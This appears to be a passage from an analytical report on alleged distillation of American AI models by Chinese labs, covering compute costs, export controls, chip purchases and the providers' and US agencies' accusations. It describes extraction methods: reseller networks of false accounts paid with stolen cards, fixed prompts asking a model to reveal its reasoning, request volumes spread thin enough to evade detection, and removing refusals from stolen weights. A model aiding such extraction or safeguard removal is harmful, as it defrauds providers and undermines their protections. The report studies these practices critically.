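The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is much less certain. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, used 10,000 to 25,000 in his newsletter Interconnects when he estimated the size of earlier campaigns against Claude. At 10,000 tokens, fine-tuning on 151 million exchanges would take about 10% as much computing power as pretraining, and at 25,000 about 24%. Even at 25,000, 750 H100s would finish the fine-tuning in four weeks.

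The higher figures probably overstate the computing power needed, because a coding agent usually resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a session grows steadily to 50,000 tokens over 50 requests. The exchanges average about 25,000 tokens, but each adds only about 1,000 new ones. A copier who trains once on the finished session therefore processes only 50,000 tokens in total. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude for engineering work, so some of the 151 million exchanges were not for collecting answers.

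The table's figure for reinforcement learning could be far too low for a model that practises long software tasks. A run ten times as large would take about 41,000 H100-days, almost half as much as the pretraining. Lambert writes that generation uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning and that the student model has to do this generation itself. In the table, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but 57% of the chip time.

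### Which costs copied data reduces

Copied answers do not much reduce the computing power needed for pretraining. An individual lab can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model, such as Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in both base and finished versions. A small lab that starts from the base model and adds copied data needs computing power only for the later stages. But somebody still has to pretrain the base model, so Chinese developers as a group cannot avoid pretraining by borrowing from one another.

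Text written by models can also be used in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Kimi, reports using about 10 trillion tokens of it. To collect that much from a rival, a copier would need 5 billion exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, 33 times the Alibaba figure. Training on that text would still take the usual amount of computing power per token.

However, a model can learn more from better text with the same computing power. *Kimi K2* reports an experiment in which an early version of the model was trained on the same factual texts ten times and then correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge. When it was instead trained once on each of ten different rewrites, it answered 28.9% correctly. Developers do not need a frontier model for this kind of rewriting, so it gives them little reason to copy one.

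Copied data can save far more computing power in reinforcement learning. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's samples beat the one that did its own reinforcement learning and needed far less computing power. If each step of reinforcement learning used 512 attempts, and these were as long on average as the R1 samples, the 10,000 steps took at least eight times as much arithmetic as one pass through the 800,000 samples, not counting the computing used for R1 itself.

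A lab copying a model can also use that model to prepare exercises for its own reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the software environments developers had been working in. This saves specialists' time, and some chip time if fewer exercises turn out to be faulty or too hard, but the student model still has to generate its own attempts.

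Savings on failed experiments are harder to estimate. *Kimi K2* describes comparisons of attention designs that took between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, so about 3,300 of the largest would take as much computing power as the final pretraining run. Moonshot also trained a mid-sized model in which some internal values grew so large that they could have destabilized training, and it developed a fix before training the full-sized model. A collection of Claude's answers to programming questions would not have revealed that problem. A lab can ask Claude for help with such work, though, and Anthropic says that Alibaba used it for research on model architecture.

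Training on a teacher model's outputs can also make the student model worse. Lambert regards adding such outputs to a training recipe as a research problem, and a lab needs chips to find out which ones help.

Copied data reduces the computing power needed to serve users only if it lets a developer offer a smaller model with the same abilities. A developer serving a very large model doesn't get this saving. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch because its chips could not keep up with demand, according to reporting by The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*.

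### Computation on the provider's chips

A lab that copies a model also benefits from computing power supplied by the model's developer. Claude's answers are computed on chips that Anthropic owns or rents, so a Chinese lab that collects those answers is in effect importing computation that US export controls would make hard to buy. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". He argues that a lab with more money than chips to spend it on will find it much easier to get access to a banned model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors and set them up.

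The amount of computation that a copier imports directly may be quite small. American providers do not publish the size of their best models, so suppose that the teacher has 100 billion active weights. Generating 0.3 trillion tokens then takes

2 × 10¹¹ × (3.0 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

or about 7,000 H100-days at 10% of peak speed. Spread over the three months from May to July, that is the work of fewer than 80 chips. Longer exchanges or a larger teacher would raise the number, but a big Chinese company could probably find 80 chips, or several hundred, without much trouble. It does not have a model that gives the same answers.

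Most of the value of copied answers comes from computation the provider did earlier, when it pretrained the teacher model, ran reinforcement learning and tried ideas that failed. The provider did that work once and every answer draws on it, so the computation used to generate the answers is a poor measure of their value to a copier.

A developer directly imports more computing power when it uses a model to process data in bulk. Lambert says his team used millions of chip-hours to make synthetic data for Olmo 3. That is the same order of magnitude as the estimated 2.1 million H100-hours for pretraining Kimi K2, though the comparison is loose because his team used a different type of chip. Much of this work is cleaning and rewriting existing text, which many models can do. A Chinese lab can send the work to an American service to save its own chip time, or it can use that time to run an open-weight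 model itself and avoid relying on an outside provider.

Anthropic also alleges that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. That would have freed some of Moonshot's chips, though about 30,000 requests a day is a small load for a popular service.

### The chips behind recent Chinese models

Moonshot reports that it trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market, and the United States barred its sale to China in late 2023.

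The evidence on K3, released in July 2026, comes from journalists and the US government. The Information reported that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, and had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because none had enough alone. Moonshot's engineers then improved the network between the separate data centres. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of buying servers with Blackwell-line GB300 chips and of using more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the White House account, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

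Hess (2026) points out in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that whether Moonshot broke US law depends partly on where the chips were, because the law did not yet restrict renting chips abroad.

Training K3 takes much more computing power than training K2. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists K3 in its references as having 104 billion active weights, and NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, the pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 280,000 H100-days, which is more than a year on 750 H100s. Fine-tuning K3 on the copied data in the example would take about a week on the same chips.

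Moonshot has continued to look for more Nvidia hardware since then. Bloomberg reported contracts from August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell product. *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, in The Standard, reports that the contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350% above the going US rate. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds the usual eight chips and each chip does the work of two H100s, the 32 servers together could fine-tune K2 on the copied data in about three days, while pretraining K2 would take five and a half months.

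Moonshot also sought much larger clusters. It discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to CNBC sources cited in UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. Two sources said Moonshot wanted the capacity to serve users, and one knew of an interest in training. In November, Moonshot dropped a US$150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US government announced its rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

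Less is known about other developers. The claim that several of them also used Blackwell chips comes from DePue alone. The Standard mentions a reported order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over US$35 billion. Such cards usually lack the fast links that large training runs need, so they are probably more useful for running models than for training them.

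Chinese chips can handle large training runs. Huawei reported in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) that it had pretrained a model with 135 billion weights, all of them active, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend processors. By the rule of six, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the estimate for K2. Huawei has an interest in showing that its chips work, but the result makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers need Nvidia chips to pretrain a large model.

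Supply may be a bigger obstacle than whether the chips work, because a lab falls behind while it waits for servers. Moonshot relies heavily on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, to run K3, although Beijing has discouraged companies from using the chip. According to The Information, customers wait up to six months for the large Chinese-made servers that could replace H20s.

### Whether chip limits also limit copying

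Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. According to Anthropic, a lab needs advanced chips to extract a model's abilities at scale, so restricting chips limits copying as well as ordinary training. The company has long supported export controls, which help protect its lead.

The worked example does not support the narrow version of this claim. A copier needs almost no chips to collect answers, and a few hundred chips for days or weeks to train on them. Anthropic's counts also rose while chip controls were in force, from 16 million exchanges for three labs in February 2026 to 151 million for Alibaba alone between May and July. Better detection may account for some of the rise, but the controls did not keep the volume low.

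The wider version of the argument is stronger because chip limits restrict the size of the model that learns from the answers, the reinforcement learning that follows and the number of people who can use the result. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that distillation lets a lab extract what a rival's reinforcement learning has produced, but that chips still "very much matter".

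A shortage of chips also gives labs a reason to copy. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher says that a shortage of chips and good data led some Chinese labs to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. To that extent, copied data substitutes for chips, and tighter controls on hardware would increase demand for it. But copied data also gives a lab more use for chips, because the improved model is worth training further and more people want to use it.

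Moonshot's behaviour suggests that copied answers cannot replace advanced chips. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, so if the allegation is right, Moonshot had plenty of copied data. It still sought thousands of Blackwell chips, and the disputed contracts suggest that it would pay about four and a half times the American price for some of them.

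By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake it. Companies that can afford enough chips may still copy. Alibaba was reportedly part of the same huge order for graphics cards and, by Anthropic's account, ran the largest copying campaign of all.

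### Cheap models and the falling cost of catching up

Some people take cheap Chinese models as proof that chip controls have failed. SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted Moonshot's low cost figures for training K2 with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend developing and training their models. The same article described Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, as a strong critic of them.

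A low figure for the final training run is plausible. K2's pretraining is estimated at 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about US$4 million at an assumed rent of US$2 an hour. But this excludes experiments, staff, data and everything after pretraining, much of which the American figures include. Moonshot also trained K2 on Nvidia chips, so K2 is not evidence that a lab can do without them. Still, the low figure shows that a company can train a strong model with a modest number of chips if it uses them well.

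Copying may also have kept costs down. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come only from engineering, citing the American companies' accusations of mass extraction. The argument is reasonable, but those accusations do not establish how much computing power the copied data saved. Lambert doubts that the data was crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training, and considers the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February negligible for DeepSeek's next model.

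Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that training keeps getting cheaper and that DeepSeek's low costs were about what one would expect from that trend. He estimated the improvement at roughly a factor of four a year. Companies use the savings to train better models, so a lab with more chips keeps its advantage. If one lab has ten times the computing power of another and a new method makes both four times as efficient, the ratio between them is still ten to one.

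Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found a somewhat slower rate. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012 (with a plausible range of five to fourteen months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Both estimates predate most of the reinforcement learning in current models, so they may be a poor guide to how fast the computing power needed for reasoning or coding ability falls.

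These rates still help check how much general progress can explain. At these rates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 20 to 27 months to reach the leader's present level. AI Under Heaven estimates that a Chinese equivalent usually appears after four to six months. In five months, general progress would cut the computing power needed by only 35% to 44%.

Something else must account for the difference. The Chinese labs may have more chips than outsiders assume, as the Blackwell reports suggest. Their models may also be less capable than their test scores suggest. Copied data would help too, since it gives a lab the results of reinforcement learning without most of the computation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank worried about copying, acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate gains from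 Chinese engineering from those due to distillation.

Moonshot has measured some of the engineering gains. In its experiments, a model that used one in 48 of its specialised sub-networks for each token was compared with less sparse models trained to the same loss. A model that used one in eight needed 1.69 times as much computation, and one that used one in 32, as DeepSeek-V3 does, needed 1.15 times as much. Moonshot says that a sparser design, other changes to the architecture and better training and data recipes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. At the two rates above, that equals eight to eleven months of ordinary progress. A gain of this size could have happened without copying, though the better data recipes could include copied answers.

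Amodei's argument applies well to gains like these, because the leader can adopt a sparser design as easily as the follower, and Moonshot publishes many of its methods. It applies less well to gains from copying. The company with the best model has no stronger model to learn from, so cheap access to a frontier model's answers helps only its rivals. Lambert notes that frontier labs use their own unreleased models to teach the models they sell, but the leader has to train such a teacher first.

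Moonshot appears to be putting its efficiency gains into larger models, as Amodei's argument implies it would. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, describes a report that the company plans to make K4 significantly larger than K3 and is seeking more Blackwell chips to train it.

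## How outputs of American models have reached Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers in large numbers has to get them indirectly. Most public information about this comes from US agencies and the American companies whose models the labs allegedly copied. Chinese researchers have described a smaller, more open form of the practice in their papers.

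### How the outputs travel

Chinese developers usually get access through proxy resellers, businesses that sell use of a model through their own accounts. According to Anthropic, these resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. A lab's requests can then reach the provider mixed with those of programmers who only want to use the model. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. When Anthropic closes an account in such a network, a new one replaces it.

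A lab can also own the reseller. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set one up through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. The shell company sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges for training. That is plausible, though a reseller interested only in profit might also offer just the two most popular American brands.

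Resellers handle their customers' requests and the model's replies, and Anthropic says they often save both without telling the customer. Some sell the transcripts. SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition, allegedly bought transcripts of Claude sessions from data vendors and used them in training. Such transcripts are useful because they contain real users' problems, which a lab would otherwise have to invent. They are also hard to trace, because the provider sees a customer using the model normally, and the lab that gets the text may never have contacted the provider.

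Some labs have allegedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools. The customer gets Claude's answer under a Chinese brand, and the lab can keep the question and answer as a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges.

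Xiaomi, which makes phones and the MiMo models, allegedly used a variant of this in which it answered customers with MiMo, saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude to produce better training data. Most of this activity began as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract developers whose sessions it could reuse. Companies often offer free trials, so the timing is weak evidence of the motive.

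Forwarding also exposed customers' data to an American company. Anthropic says that requests relayed by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. It also says that a Kimi user, probably linked to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent Claude surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu.

A lab can also get model outputs without using false accounts. WildChat, published in 2024 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them. The s1 paper released its 1,000 Gemini reasoning traces. OpenAI has released open-weight models that anyone can download and query without limit. Web pages also contain answers that people copied from chatbots, so a developer may train on some without meaning to.

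OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction, according to The Straits Times. Someone who downloads a public dataset of such outputs may never have agreed to either company's terms. But the answers in these datasets usually come from older models. A lab still needs access to the newest model to get its reasoning on problems the lab chooses.

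### Disclosures from February to June 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, described OpenAI's evidence as accounts that it associated with DeepSeek employees and traffic through third-party routers, which are services that pass requests on to various models. According to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said in the memo that DeepSeek was using American models' outputs to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. Mahmood, testifying to the same committee in April, quoted the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". None of these sources gives a number of exchanges, so it is hard to compare the alleged campaign with the ones Anthropic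 described.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini, Google's model, write out its full reasoning. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google thinks the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and names no Chinese lab. Lawfare lists the 100,000 prompts beside accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic in an article about Chinese labs, but the figure is not evidence against any of those labs.

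Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to three labs:

- MiniMax had more than 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, aimed at agents, coding, data analysis and image understanding.
- DeepSeek had more than 150,000. Some asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and others asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept.

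Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic used the metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and found that it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These links are much better evidence than a Chinese internet address, which could belong to anyone.

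The case against MiniMax also rests on timing. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model in question, and then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also tend to switch to the newest model, so the quick switch is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic did not say when any of the three campaigns began or ended.

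In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation in a memo. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running campaigns to distil American models. He argued that this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department then told its diplomats, in a cable that named Moonshot and MiniMax, to raise the issue with foreign governments.

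In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba and its Qwen lab of using more than 25,000 false accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*. That was more than the three campaigns in the February post combined.

### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew.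 They also say that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. (A subscription costs a fixed amount each month, so heavy use makes each answer cheap.)

The advisory is more specific than earlier government statements about which American models were used to develop which Chinese ones. It says that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data and K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. It also says that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that, by mid-2026, Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

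Some of these details are inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models including GPT-5 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, both of which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own machines without an OpenAI account.

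The claim about Fable and K3 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, an attempt on Fable that Zhipu (Z.AI) abandoned. It says Moonshot mostly used Opus. The two accounts may both be right, since Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic linking them to Moonshot, but the agencies do not explain what their claim is based on.

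In the advisory, the agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference doesn't hold, because a company can collect a great deal of data and still owe most of its progress to pretraining and its own reinforcement learning. They have better support for saying that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of US$5.6 million excludes the cost of any data taken from other models, since the figure covers little besides chip time.

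### Anthropic's September figures

Two days later, Anthropic published a report that accused seven Chinese labs and gave exchange counts for five. The counts total about 190 million, which TuttoTech's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba, Moonshot AI e DeepSeek* (2026) rounds to nearly 200 million. The table shows them beside Anthropic's earlier figures, with daily averages calculated by dividing each total by the length of its period.

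| Disclosed | Company | Period covered | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | 13 million | unknown |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | 3.4 million | unknown |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | 150,000 | unknown |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | unclear |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million |
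| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Adding these totals together may count some exchanges twice. The June and September figures for Alibaba both cover May and at least part of June, and Anthropic does not say how much of the earlier count is included in the later one. If both figures are accurate, Alibaba's total from April to July is between 151 million and 180 million. The sum of every row is 235 million, of which up to 29 million may be duplicates. The advisory probably covers some of the same activity, but it gives no totals by company.

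The different counting periods also distort the ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but Anthropic counted it over two weeks and Moonshot's over three months. During those two weeks, DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day as Moonshot's average. It is unknown whether DeepSeek kept up that rate for longer.

Alibaba's campaign sought the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mainly on software engineering and long agentic tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The requests contained the same fixed instruction to reveal the reasoning, which let Anthropic link thousands of accounts to a single effort (Exame, 2026). After Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

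At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot forwarded its 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent about 56 in ten days, fewer than an office worker could easily send. A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts would therefore miss Moonshot's, even though it would catch Alibaba's.

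Zhipu used 273 accounts in one ten-day operation against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Zhipu also wanted to improve its models' cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3. It built security exercises from public lists of software faults, collected solutions from another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Only Anthropic and the other company, which Anthropic does not name, can see this traffic.

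### What Chinese researchers have published

Not all of this is secret. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published in November 2026, shows that distillation has spread from university experiments into industry. Some companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

The clearest example is a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that turned about 5,000 o1 answers into 10,750 training examples. The researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, for the translation. In their November 2024 paper, they warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the next breakthrough.

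In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. A smaller model then learned from the plans how to divide such work. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

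In these papers, Chinese developers themselves describe training on the outputs of American models, which is good evidence that they did so. The papers are poor evidence about the alleged campaigns, however. They mostly involve smaller student models and thousands of examples, while the alleged campaigns involved millions of exchanges, and researchers in many countries publish similar work. A company collecting answers through false accounts would also have little reason to write a paper about it.

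### How far to trust the numbers

Almost every count of exchanges comes from the provider that says its model was copied. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic wants tighter export controls and government action against distillation. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) makes a similar point about Google's report, calling it a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. The figures may still be right, but the providers' stake in the dispute is a reason to want confirmation from an independent party who has seen the logs.

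There is some confirmation that the practice exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek, and the US agencies' advisory names six companies, including five of the seven labs in Anthropic's September report. But the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own reports, in which case the advisory is not independent evidence. The advisory doesn't name the other two labs, Xiaomi and SenseTime, so the public case against them rests on Anthropic's claims.

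It is difficult to tell which company an exchange came from when resellers serve many customers. Anthropic says that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had attributed every request from those accounts to Alibaba, Alibaba's total would be too high and the other two companies' totals too low. The fixed instruction in Alibaba's requests helps distinguish them from the others, but Anthropic has not said how many of the 151 million contained it.

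An exchange also doesn't always produce a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and that some of Alibaba's were for engineering work. A lab may discard much of what it collects, and may never train on forwarded customer requests. The evidence of training is strongest for SenseTime, which allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and then start and monitor the training runs. If so, Anthropic could read the code and the results in its own logs.

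Other errors make the counts too low. Anthropic could count only what it noticed, and Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies detect misuse of their models "with mixed success". Transcripts bought from a reseller would look like normal use in the logs. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published comparable counts by lab, so the true total for all American models could be much higher.

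The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained. The Shanghai researchers needed only 5,000 answers. Anthropic says its own experiments showed large improvements in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic has an interest in reporting this too, but the finding is consistent with the s1 result. A lab might learn more from 100,000 carefully chosen answers than from 10 million collected carelessly.

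It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that several Chinese labs have collected outputs of American models on a large scale, and that at least some of them trained on those outputs. The exact totals and each company's share are much less certain.

### The replies

Beijing rejects the accusations. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation and that the United States was pursuing a monopoly in AI. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, as Associated Press (2026) reported.

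This reply mostly avoids the specific allegation. Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to distillation itself, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the stolen cards and the evasion of its access limits. Chinese officials seem to have addressed the issue more directly in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised it in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

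Chinese policy encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make models cheaper to use. The government documents that Reuters read contain no instruction to distil American models. Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. This suggests the companies do not think they have clear official permission.

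DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. Exame reports that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment on Anthropic's report.

DeepSeek addressed the question earlier, in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that the pretraining data for R1's base model came from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, it acknowledged, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. This limited denial concerned only one model and came ten months before the requests that Anthropic says it received from DeepSeek in July 2026.

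The Commerce Ministry also accused the United States of "double standards", and the charge has support outside China. Ars Technica called Google's description of copying as theft "a somewhat loaded position". American labs trained their models on books, articles and code, mostly without the authors' permission, and many of those authors have sued. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a case brought by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

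American companies can reply that they sell their models' answers under contract, and that opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud whatever the buyer does with the text. That addresses part of the charge, but it does not explain why a company that took millions of books without asking should expect much sympathy when someone takes its models' answers. The charge is about fairness, though, and is no reason to doubt that the copying took place.

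## Leaked weights, training data and trade secrets

A Chinese lab can benefit from an American model without querying it. Someone could steal the model's weights, a contractor could lose or sell its training data, or an engineer could take knowledge of how it was built to a new job. These routes differ a lot in how much computing power they save and how long the benefit lasts.

### What a stolen model would provide

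A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including any that users haven't discovered yet. The thief can also read the probability the model gives to every possible token, and could use these probabilities to train a student model, either by Hinton's original distillation method or by correcting each token of the student's own attempts. With some further training, the thief could probably remove the refusals the developer built in.

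A file of stolen weights is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1 terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief also needs the software that runs the model, though good engineers could probably rebuild it.

Running the model is harder. Suppose the thief uses eight Nvidia H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Together they have 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the weights and leave 128 gigabytes for conversations. The model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation to avoid recomputing them. If these take up 0.1 megabytes per token and the average conversation is 50,000 tokens long, as it might be in a coding session, each conversation needs 5 gigabytes, so the eight chips can handle 25 conversations at once.

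To write the next token of every conversation, each chip has to read roughly everything in its memory:

141 GB ÷ 4,800 GB per second ≈ 0.029 seconds

Each conversation therefore gets about 34 tokens per second. The table compares eight chips with a group of 32.

| | 8 H200s | 32 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left after loading the weights | 128 GB | 3,500 GB |
| Conversations at once | 25 | 700 |
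| Tokens per second, all conversations | 850 | 24,000 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 106 | 750 |

The larger group generates seven times as much text per chip, because the weights fill a smaller share of its memory. Both columns are upper limits, since real systems lose time sending data between chips. At the larger group's rate, a public service that generates a trillion tokens a day would need about 15,500 H200s.

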